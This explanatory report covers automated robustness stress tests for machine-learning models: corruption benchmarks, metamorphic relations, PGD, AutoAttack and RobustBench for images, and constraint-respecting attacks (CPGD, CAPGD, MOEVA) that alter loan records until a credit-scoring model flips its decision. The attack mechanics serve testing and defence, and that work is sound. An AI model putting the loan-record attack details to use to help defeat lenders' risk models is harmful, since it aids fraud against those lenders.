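# Extending automated stress tests from image models to tabular and language models

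## How a perturbation stress test works

In a perturbation stress test, a program changes a machine-learning model's inputs in controlled ways, runs the model on the changed inputs and counts how often the output is still correct. Each change is called a perturbation, such as blurring a photograph, adding a typing error to a sentence or raising the income in a loan application. Ordinary evaluation measures accuracy on a fixed set of examples, but a model that does well on those examples can still fail on slightly different versions of them. Researchers developed the method largely on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and have since extended it to models that work on tables and text.

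In this report, a stress test is a set of perturbations that a program applies and scores automatically. The term has other meanings elsewhere. Banks and their supervisors use it for an exercise that estimates what a recession or a fall in house prices would do to a bank's capital. That exercise changes assumptions about the economy, not individual records. Some software engineers use it for load tests, which measure how many requests a service can handle before it slows down or crashes, not whether its answers are right. Usage also varies within machine learning. *Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation*, a workshop paper, builds its tests from naturally occurring examples that meet chosen criteria.

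### One test, from input to score

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small photographs, each with a label such as "frog" or "truck". Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, used its 10,000 test pictures to examine a classifier that labels 94.7% of them correctly when nobody has altered them. In one of their tests, a program takes a picture, changes its brightness to a chosen severity level between 0 and 5, and passes the result to the classifier. It compares the predicted class with the label and records 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Having done this for the whole set, it takes the average:

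r = (1/n) · Σ 1[M(π(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

Here n is the number of pictures, xᵢ is the i-th picture, yᵢ is its label, π is the perturbation at the chosen severity, and M is the model. The term 1[·] equals 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. At severity 0, the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

The same loop works on text. Arif and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labeled for whether the two questions mean the same thing. They defined severity as the number of edits, so level 1 adds one typo and level 5 adds five.

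Every such test has four parts. The generator produces the changed inputs. The budget, often written ε, caps the size of the change. The oracle is the rule that determines the correct output after the change, and the score summarizes many trials as one number. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library for attacks on language models, has a similar structure. A transformation and a search method generate candidates, constraints limit them, and a goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. This structure has no equivalent of the score because each attack concerns a single input.

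The budget and the oracle depend on each other, because the original label gives the correct answer only if the alteration is small enough. A slightly brighter picture of a frog still shows a frog. If the picture is brightened until it is completely white, the label no longer describes it, and a classifier that disagrees with the label hasn't made a meaningful error. This limit is difficult to set automatically. Arif and colleagues tried the Kernel Inception Distance, a statistical measure of image realism, but found altered CIFAR-10 pictures with equal values where one was recognisable and another was not. They leave the choice of threshold to someone who knows the application.

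The oracle doesn't have to use the label. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes two measures for images. The first compares the model's output with the true label, and the second compares it with the model's own output on the unchanged image. In the second, a change of class is called a flip. Counting flips avoids the cost of labeling, but a classifier that assigns every image to the same class has no flips, however inaccurate it is.

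Robustness scores can be misleading. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe one that divides accuracy on perturbed inputs by accuracy on clean ones. Suppose model A falls from 95% to 76% and model B from 80% to 72%. The ratios are 0.80 and 0.90, so B looks more robust, although A is still right more often on perturbed inputs. Averages over a whole test suite can also mislead, because adding mild perturbations raises the average without any change in the model. *Towards Systematic Evaluation* reports that, in its own tests, design choices can change the conclusions.

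A stress test result also needs a pass mark to be judged against. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe an industrial procedure that starts by setting the largest tolerable deviation from normal behaviour at a given intensity of perturbation. If the model narrowly exceeds this limit, the engineer lowers the intensity until the deviation is within it, which shows how much perturbation the model can tolerate. If the model exceeds the limit by a wide margin, the engineer reports that and stops. The tolerable deviation depends on the use, and Ben Braiek and Khomh expect it to be far smaller for a clinical decision aid than for a spam filter.

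### Sampled damage and the search for the worst case

A corruption imitates damage that happens anyway, such as camera shake, fog, a missing value or a slip on the keyboard. The generator draws it from a list, without regard to the model under test. An adversarial example comes out of a search: a program tries changes within the budget, keeps those that push the model towards an error, and stops when the output is wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference in two formulas. Corruption robustness is an average over a set C of corruptions,

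E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

and adversarial robustness is a minimum over all small additions δ to the pixels,

min over ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

where f is the classifier, x an input with label y, and b the budget. The expression ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the addition; with p = ∞ it is simply the largest change to any single pixel value. Read literally, the formula picks one δ for all inputs. Attackers ordinarily pick a new one for each, and worst-case accuracy is then the share of inputs on which no permitted change causes an error.

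Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. If a program tries ten changes on each of 100 pictures and the model fails on exactly one change per picture, average accuracy is 90% but worst-case accuracy is zero. Which score matters depends mostly on whether anyone gains from the failure. A card thief will search for the one change in ten that makes the model fail, whereas natural changes such as fog aren't chosen for that purpose.

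Doing well on one kind of test also doesn't reliably carry over to the other. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that training a model on worst-case examples can sharply lower its accuracy on corrupted images, especially those altered by fog or contrast changes. Two earlier studies, one by Hendrycks and Dietterich, had found that adversarial defences helped on datasets of smaller images. These mixed results left the question open, so a tester should measure both.

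A white-box search uses the model's internals, usually the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error would grow as each pixel's value increased. A black-box search uses only the model's outputs, so it also works on a model available only through a supplier's interface. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) combine the two approaches. They train a decision tree to imitate the black-box model, use a logic solver to compute inputs on which the tree breaks an expected rule, and try those inputs on the real model. If the real model doesn't break the rule on an input, they add that input to the tree's training data. On 90 models, this method could outperform random testing in both finding violations and efficiency.

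If a search finds no change that alters the model's output, that proves little, since a better search might find one. Proving that no change within the budget alters the output requires a mathematical method called formal verification, and Awadid and Robert warn that some models are too complex for it.

### Pixels, table rows and tokens

A program represents an image as an array of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, all on the same scale from 0 to 255. Adding 2 to any of them, as long as the result doesn't exceed 255, produces another valid image that looks the same to a person. A stress test can therefore use the same ε for the whole array.

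Table rows lack this uniformity. In a small example from Sharma and Wehrheim, a loan application lists an income in thousands of dollars, a number of children and the duration of a contract. Adding 2 to the income changes little, but adding 2 to the number of children describes a different family. Other columns hold categories, which many models receive in one-hot encoding, as a row of zeros with a single 1. "Rents", "owns" and "lives with parents" become 1-0-0, 0-1-0 and 0-0-1. Adding 0.1 to each of those numbers doesn't produce a valid category, and the only sensible perturbation is to move the 1 to another position. Some columns are also calculated from others. A monthly instalment follows from the loan amount, the interest rate and the term, so a program that changes only the amount creates an impossible record.

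The models also differ. Models for tabular data are often gradient-boosted trees, which are made up of decision trees. A decision tree sorts records by a series of thresholds. In Sharma and Wehrheim's tree for their loan example, an applicant with a contract shorter than 10 gets no loan if their income is below 30 and a high loan otherwise. An applicant with a contract of 10 or longer gets a medium loan if their income is below 50 and a high loan otherwise. Gradient boosting builds many small trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

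The sum is still a step function. In the loan tree, if the contract is 10, raising an applicant's income from 30 to 49 leaves the loan unchanged, but if the income is 30, raising the contract from 9 to 10 changes it. The output can change only when an input crosses a threshold, and the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it does. The gradient is zero on every step and undefined at the edges, so it gives an image-style white-box search no direction to follow.

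Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats a document as a set of tokens t₁ to tₙ, each with its own numeric representation. No token lies halfway between "good" and "great", so a generator has to swap, insert or delete whole tokens or characters. The number of edits can serve as a budget, but a weak one, because adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

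### Expected relations in place of known answers

Labels are expensive, and for some problems nobody knows the right output. Software testers faced this problem long before machine learning was common. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that computes the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily check the answer. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. A different distance exposes a fault. A matching distance is much weaker evidence that the program is correct, because a program that always returned zero would also pass.

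A metamorphic relation is an expected link between the outputs for an original input and a changed version of it. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, calls these the source input and the follow-up input, and notes that once someone has written the relation, a program can apply it to millions of inputs without labels.

Invariance is the relation closest to the image test. When a tester replaces "good" with "great" in a film review, a sentiment classifier, which sorts texts into positive and negative, should give the same class as before. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, but *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the test doesn't show which.

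A directional relation predicts which way the output should move. Pysmennyi, Kyslyi and Kleshch (2025), in *AI-Driven Tools in Modern Software Quality Assurance*, give the example of a bankruptcy record, which should lower a credit score. They also found a fault on the live European job-search portal EURES, where adding a restrictive keyword to a search increased the number of results. Sharma and Wehrheim's rule for loans is that if two applicants differ in only one column, the one with the higher value there must not get a smaller loan. Their decision tree satisfies this rule for income but not for contract duration. An applicant with an income of 30 and a contract of 9 gets a high loan, while the same applicant with a contract of 10 gets a medium one. The tree classifies all five training records correctly, so accuracy on those records would not have revealed the fault.

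Relations can also compare columns. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) requires a payment more than 90 days late to lower a credit score more than one 30 to 59 days late. Otherwise, a borrower could gain by paying even later.

Invariance tests alone can make a model look better than it is, because a model that ignores most of its input passes them easily. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, ran both invariance tests and tests in which the prediction should change, using about 200 short reviews. The predicted class stayed the same for 100% of texts after synonym swaps, 98.5% after typos and 96.5% after changes in word order. When they inserted a negation, which should have reversed the class, it changed in only 28.5% of cases. The gap is wide, though the test itself may account for some of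 it, since a template that inserts "not" won't reverse the sentiment of every review.

A stress test on numeric outputs needs a tolerance. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) tested models that predict heart disease and required that raising a risk factor lower the predicted risk by no more than 0.01. With only 61 test patients, the results are illustrative at best. One model, a logistic regression, had learned a negative weight for cholesterol, so raising cholesterol lowered the predicted risk for every patient. The violation rate was only 80.3%, because the decrease stayed within the tolerance for the other twelve patients. Such a high rate may result from a bad relation or bad data as easily as from a bad model.

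The researchers then deliberately reversed the sign of the blood-pressure column, and that model's violation rate for blood pressure fell from 67.2% to 0%. It fell only because a filter for physiologically possible values had rejected all 61 records, leaving nothing to test. Wu and colleagues explain this, yet their abstract still counts the drop as a shift in the violation rate. A score should always come with the number of records it is based on.

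With text, the weak point is more often the comparison of outputs. Terragni's *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, including GPT-4, with an average failure rate of 18%. When his group checked 937 of the failures by hand, about 62% were genuine. If that sample is typical, the true rate is nearer 11%. The paper traces some of the false alarms to questions with several acceptable answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer and then the other has made no mistake. A test that checks whether two numbers are equal avoids this problem, and a false alarm there means that the metamorphic relation itself was wrong.

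The four parts are easy to combine for images because arithmetic on pixels generates the changes, a single ε limits their size, the original label serves as the oracle, and accuracy is the score. A tester must rebuild some of these parts when the input is a loan application, a card payment or a paragraph of text.

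## Image classifiers

Researchers have settled on standard versions of both tests for images, the one that samples corruptions and the one that searches for the worst case. A tester can apply them to a new classifier with almost no adjustment.

### ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that classifiers usually have to sort into 1,000 classes. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a damaged copy of the test photographs. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption in four groups. The noise group imitates effects such as low light and bit errors. The blur group covers poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and fast movement toward the object. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the digital group contains contrast changes, local stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, so every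 photograph has 75 damaged versions.

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does. To make the results comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error for corruption c is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(model, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

where E is the share of images that a network gets wrong at severity s, and both sums run over the five severity levels. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

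ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, has corruption errors of 80, 82 and 83% for noise, 75, 89, 78 and 80% for blur, 78, 75, 66 and 57% for weather, and 71, 85, 77 and 77% for the digital group. The mean of these 15 values is 76.9%. The published mCE is slightly lower, at 76.7%, presumably because it comes from unrounded values.

ResNet-50 also makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on undamaged photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), so its lower corruption error does not necessarily mean it is more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error at every level before dividing. Suppose AlexNet's errors at the five levels of some corruption are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and ResNet-50's are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%. The ordinary corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. After subtracting the clean errors, the ratio is 130.5/132.5, or 98%.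 ResNet-50 is better at every level in this example, but its accuracy falls almost as much as AlexNet's. Its actual relative mCE over all 15 corruptions was 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, did improve on AlexNet, with 80.1%.

These figures describe networks from 2019 and earlier, but the benchmark's rules are less dated. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, since a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions, one for each group, for checking progress during development.

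### The projected gradient step

A worst-case test needs a rule for which changes count as small. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the L∞ ball, the set of all pictures in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. The usual ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets a program raise or lower each of a picture's 3,072 values by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and it may change all of them at once. Each value then has up to 17 settings, so the number of permitted pictures can have nearly 3,800 digits, which is too many for any program to try.

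Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches the ball in small steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps, y is the correct label and θ is the set of model parameters. The loss, L, grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. The sign of each entry in the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising that pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The program moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection, Π, then brings any value that has left the ball back to its edge.

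For example, a pixel might start at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a maximum change (ε) of 8 and a step size (α) of 2. If the gradient stays positive, PGD moves the pixel to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. The older fast gradient sign method makes a single jump of size ε. PGD recalculates the gradient after each step, so it can change direction when the gradient does.

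The search could still get stuck at a poor result. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended in different places, but at very similar loss values. This led the team to conjecture that no other method relying only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD.

They also used the search to train models. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted picture:

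min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed changes δ. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of pictures and trains the model on the results. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classified 46% of test pictures correctly under their strongest attacks.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Since an attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, a weak one makes a model look more robust than it is. For several years, researchers chose the attacks and settings used to test their own defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size and choice of loss.

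With the usual loss, cross-entropy, PGD has no direction to follow when a model gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, because the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A developer can cause this by accident, for example by multiplying all of a model's final scores by 1,000, which leaves every decision the same but can reduce the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 defence with nearly all its gradient entries at zero, and dividing its scores by a constant gave a much more accurate measure of its robustness.

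Their replacement loss compares the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring other class, then divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't change when every score is multiplied by the same number. They also automated the step size. It starts at 2ε, and the program halves it when too few recent steps have raised the loss, then resumes from the best point so far. On 43 models, the most successful ordinary version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy. Automatic steps reduced this to 54.00%, and the new loss accounted for most of the improvement in the attack, reducing accuracy further to 48.53%.

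AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: the automatic search with each of the two losses, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a black-box attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models.

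Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, around this attack. They fixed the datasets and budgets, ran AutoAttack themselves and invited other researchers to submit stronger attacks. To enter, a model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output each time for the same picture, and not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

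*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model in each category, with its accuracy on unaltered images for comparison.

| Dataset | Budget | Models | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
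| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The 98 models in the first row average 53.44% accuracy under attack, much lower than the best model. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may not reflect more recent methods.

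The robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the category. Bunzel had to use a similar architecture for about half of the comparisons. With exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points.

Testers using a common protocol still need to use judgement about attacks. *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) presents EVAISION, an automated tool that runs four attacks, including PGD, on five image networks. Some networks were more vulnerable than others, and simpler ones sometimes resisted attacks better than complex ones. The paper recommends choosing the attack and its settings to suit each architecture. That makes sense for finding a model's weak points, but scores from differently tuned attacks are hard to compare, a problem AutoAttack was designed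 to solve.

### Four properties that make images easy to test

Automated stress tests of image classifiers need little expert help for four reasons. Almost any array of pixel values is a valid image, small changes to an image usually leave its label correct, all pixel values share one scale, and the models are differentiable, so a program can calculate gradients. Each of these properties has exceptions, even for images.

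Keeping an image valid takes very little code. After each step, the program sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255. For a loan record, it would also have to make the values follow the rules that link the columns. But a valid image can still be a picture that no camera would take. ImageNet-C, for example, creates fog with an algorithm that draws random cloud patterns, whereas real fog thickens with distance. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, offers 38 static perturbations, including artificial ones such as zig-zag lines and artistic styles. To judge realism, its developers inspected each one by hand and selected a standard set that produces valid driving images and preserves the meaning of the scene.

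Whether a change alters the correct label depends on the image as well as the change. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 when rotated by ten degrees but becomes a 9 when turned upside down, while an upside-down 8 is still an 8. If a program uses one rotation limit for all digits, it must either test the 8 over too narrow a range or count it as an error when the model reads an upside-down 6 as a 9. ImageNet-C avoids this problem because, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out, it contains no rotations, translations or occlusions.

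ImageNet-C includes fog, which can hide the object completely. Dividing a network's errors by AlexNet's doesn't correct for this, because both networks fail on nearly every picture in which the object is hidden. The ratio is then close to 1, however good the newer network is. This score looks like evidence of weak robustness, even though the pictures no longer contain the information needed to classify them.

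RobustBench limits adversarial changes to small sizes that earlier research chose so that the true label should stay the same. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption by showing people CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best model after AutoAttack altered them. They estimated that people would correctly classify only about 90% of attacked test pictures at the 8/255 limit. In the other 10% or so, the original label no longer described the altered picture well. For example, one picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the participants.

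The human study was small, and the share of spoiled pictures probably depends on the model under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Even so, the 75.28% in the table is better compared with a ceiling near 90% than with 100%. The oracle for the field's most standardised test is therefore wrong for a noticeable share of its pictures.

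A shared scale lets one ε cover the whole array, but equal pixel distances don't look equally large to people. A photograph of a black and white fence looks the same when shifted sideways by one pixel, yet values along the edges of the boards change by as much as 255, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget. The L∞ test excludes this shift but allows the change that spoiled the classification of the horse. Classifiers do fail on the kinds of changes the test excludes. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that in sequences where the size of the picture changed slightly from frame to frame, ResNet-18 changed its predicted class between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the field needed better measures of visual similarity, and researchers have since tried budgets based on spatial shifts and on colour.

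RobustBench's entry rules require models to be differentiable. Some image models are not, such as those that round pixel values to a few levels before classifying. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it is for a decision tree. RobustBench generally excludes such models because black-box attacks are less effective and attacks designed for one model are hard to standardise. Its figures therefore provide little evidence of how reliably anyone can test a model without useful gradients.

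### Cameras, weather and moving vehicles

A classifier labels each picture separately, but in a vehicle each output affects what the camera records next, so a small error can grow or correct itself. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) measured the effect of perturbations added while a system was driving. Gaussian noise reduced the share of successful runs from 100% to 86% in the Udacity test environment and from 100% to 98% in Donkey Car.

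Average jitter, a measure of unsteady driving, also rose in the successful runs, from 2.83% to 44.8% in Udacity and from 2.50% to 9.4% in Donkey Car. A tester who counted only completed runs would have missed most of the noise's effect. The benchmark also tested image segmentation, in which a model divides a street scene into road, vehicles and other parts. The same noise lowered the average segmentation score from 0.66 to 0.43.

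The worst case is harder to find in robot navigation, since a change that misleads the controller in one frame may do nothing in the next. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) looks for perturbations that work across many representative images. It first estimates which image regions consistently influence the robot's steering. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, then concentrates on those regions and balances each perturbation's effect against its size. The evaluation included a physical robot because a large change in the controller's output doesn't always change the robot's behavior much.

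Commercial and open-source tools package similar tests for people who don't do robustness research. NRTK, from the software company Kitware, generates altered images that imitate field conditions. *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* (RichardWebster and Veenhuis, 2026) uses the example of a model that finds objects in aerial images. A program varies a perturbation's settings step by step and measures the model's performance at each value. This can show where performance starts to fall, which a single average over five severity levels would hide. RichardWebster and Veenhuis present the method as a complement to field data, which remains their standard for judging robustness. Synthetic tests help a team decide in which real conditions it is worth collecting more images.

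The testing company Advai combines both kinds of test. Its *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry* describes testing object detectors with camera noise, changed lighting, rotation and fog, as well as adversarial changes. *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, also from Advai, describes testing to find the limits beyond which a model is likely to fail, so that its owner can keep its use within them. Advai acknowledges that someone inside the organisation must decide which failures are tolerable, and that a changed model needs a new assessment.

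Advai also claims that adversarial tests reliably assess robustness to natural damage. It gives no measurements, and the evidence on whether one kind of robustness carries over to the other is mixed. Attackers had already defeated one defence that Hendrycks and Dietterich examined, but it still reduced prediction flips under ordinary perturbations by 41% on a dataset of small images, a benefit that an adversarial test alone would have missed.

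### Models that combine images and text

Vision-language models produce text from a picture and a written prompt. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies PGD to such models whose internals are public. The update rule is the same as for a classifier, because the picture is still an array of numbers and the model is still differentiable. Checking the answer is harder because free text allows several correct answers, so for a picture labelled "horse", "a pony" or "a brown animal in a field" may also be right.

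Making such models robust may take far more computation than testing them. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps requires about nine times as much computation per training step, even for a small classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with 2024 methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. They concluded that progress would require better training algorithms and architectures, as well as attacks that produce only images whose original labels are still correct.

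## Credit scoring models and records that must obey rules

A credit scoring model estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan. To stress-test such models, researchers at the University of Luxembourg used records from Lending Club, an American company that arranged personal loans online. Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, describes their dataset, LCLD, which contains 1,220,092 loans. He left out columns that a lender couldn't know when the borrower applied and those with missing values in more than 30% of the training records. That left 28 columns, or 47 after one-hot encoding.

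Lending Club granted every loan in LCLD, so the data contain no rejected applications. The label records whether the borrower repaid, and about 20% of borrowers did not. The model predicts this outcome, and the tests treat a predicted default as a rejection.

In a loan record, every value can look reasonable while the record as a whole is impossible. The monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months T:

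I = L · r(1 + r)ᵀ / ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If a program raises the loan to 11,000 and changes nothing else, the record is invalid, because the instalment should now be 365.36. An instalment of 332.14 would imply an interest rate of about 0.46% a month, but the row still lists 1%. The change also makes the LCLD column for loan amount divided by annual income wrong. For a borrower who earns 50,000, that value should have risen from 0.20 to 0.22.

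### Four kinds of domain constraint

| Kind of rule | Example from the loan data | How a program can respect it |
|---|---|---|
| Range and type | The number of accounts is a whole number within the range seen in training | Clip and round the value |
| Valid category | The term is 36 or 60 months | Switch only between permitted values |
| Immutable column | Lending Club controls 19 of the columns | Leave the value alone |
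| Relation between columns | Open accounts can't outnumber all accounts | Recalculate a column or penalise the violation |

Simonetto lists nine relations for LCLD, including the rule about the term. Two others require that open accounts not exceed total accounts and that bankruptcies not exceed public records, the column that counts bankruptcies and similar entries. The remaining six are the instalment formula and five ratios, such as loan amount to income.

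A search also needs a measure of how badly a record breaks the rules. Simonetto turns each rule into a penalty that equals zero when the record obeys it. For "a must not exceed b", the penalty is max(0, a − b), so a record with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 2. For "a equals b", it is |a − b|, or about 33.2 for the loan with the outdated instalment. If a rule allows alternatives, the smallest penalty counts. For example, if the term must be 36 or 60 months, a term of 48 months has a penalty of 12. The total penalty is the sum over all rules. The equalities need a small tolerance because lenders round instalments to the cent, and genuine records would otherwise fail.

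### What counts as a small change

A single ε needs a common scale. Testers often standardise the table, expressing each value as a number of standard deviations from its column's average. If the standard deviation is 50,000 dollars for income, 12 years for age and 5 for the number of accounts, an ε of 0.5 permits changes of 25,000 dollars, 6 years or 2.5 accounts. These changes are the same size on the standardised scale, but they are not equally hard to make. Applicants cannot change their age, while almost anyone can open two accounts in a week. Adding 25,000 dollars of income requires a new job or a forged payslip.

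Simonetto uses a different scale, on which each column runs from 0 to 1, and limits the L2 distance between the old and new records to a budget ε. The change this allows in a column therefore depends on the column's extreme values. If the highest income in the data is 10 million dollars, an ε of 0.5 lets a program add about 5 million to an applicant's income. Changing a category moves the 1 in a one-hot row, which changes two entries by 1 each, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Simonetto's budgets for LCLD were 0.2 in one study and 0.5 in another, so neither allows even one change of category.

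A cost-based budget replaces distance with the effort or money that a change requires. In its simplest form, the cost is

cost(δ) = Σⱼ cⱼ · |δⱼ|

where δⱼ is the change to column j and cⱼ is the price of changing that column by one unit. An immutable column has an infinite price. If closing a credit card costs an applicant 20 dollars in time and a forged payslip costs 300, a budget of 100 allows the first and excludes the second.

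Simonetto describes several proposals of this kind. One weights columns by their importance and by the chance that a person will check them. Another also counts the financial gain, so that the search favours changes worth making. An applicant is unlikely to make an expensive change that gains them little, even if it is small in L2 distance. Cost-based budgets are easier to interpret than ε, but someone has to set the costs, and wrong costs distort the result just as a wrong scale does. When Simonetto wrote, nobody had thoroughly compared these measures with each other or with human judgement.

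### Gradient steps with repair

PGD, the standard gradient search for images, failed on loan records. Simonetto ran it on 4,000 loans that a small neural network had correctly marked as defaults. It changed the prediction for 22.20% of them, but none of the altered records obeyed the rules. He then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid record near each altered one. The solver found one for 2.43% of the loans, and the model classified all of these correctly.

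The next attempt, CPGD, puts the rules into the search itself. Instead of maximising the model's loss alone, it maximises the loss minus the total penalty:

L(x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

where the sum runs over all rules ω. This produced valid records that changed the prediction for 9.85% of the loans. An improved version, CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive PGD), uses the same objective and works as follows:

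1. The program starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
2. It takes a PGD step within the budget, using the gradient of the objective and changing only the mutable columns.
3. It blends this move with the previous one, in proportions of 75% and 25%, so that the search doesn't change direction too abruptly.
4. It repairs the record by recalculating every column that a formula determines.
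5. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if progress has slowed, as AutoAttack does.

Suppose a step lowers the loan from 10,000 to 9,600 and raises the applicant's income from 50,000 to 52,000. The repair then sets the instalment to 318.86 and the loan-to-income ratio to 0.185. Because the repair comes after the program has enforced the budget, it can push the record back over the limit or undo the change in the prediction. A final check therefore covers the budget, the rules and the predicted class.

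Simonetto measured each step's contribution by removing it. Without repair during the search, one network's accuracy on LCLD under attack was 30.4%, compared with 6.3% for the full method. On his other datasets, removing the repair made almost no difference. The larger effect on LCLD fits its rules, because six of its nine relations are formulas that a program can recalculate.

### Evolutionary search and the combined attack

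MOEVA needs only the model's predicted probabilities and the list of rules, not gradients. It starts with many copies of one loan record and creates new candidates by swapping blocks of columns between two records and then changing some values at random. It scores every candidate on its predicted probability of default, its distance from the original record and its total penalty, and searches for candidates that make all three as small as possible.

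MOEVA compares candidates on each of the three measures separately instead of combining them in a fixed formula. It favors a candidate if no other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It can therefore keep a record that slightly breaks a rule but nearly changes the prediction, and that record can lead to a valid one later. In the standard setting, MOEVA creates 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, which takes about 10,000 model predictions per loan. On the small network that had resisted CPGD, it succeeded for 97.48% of the loans.

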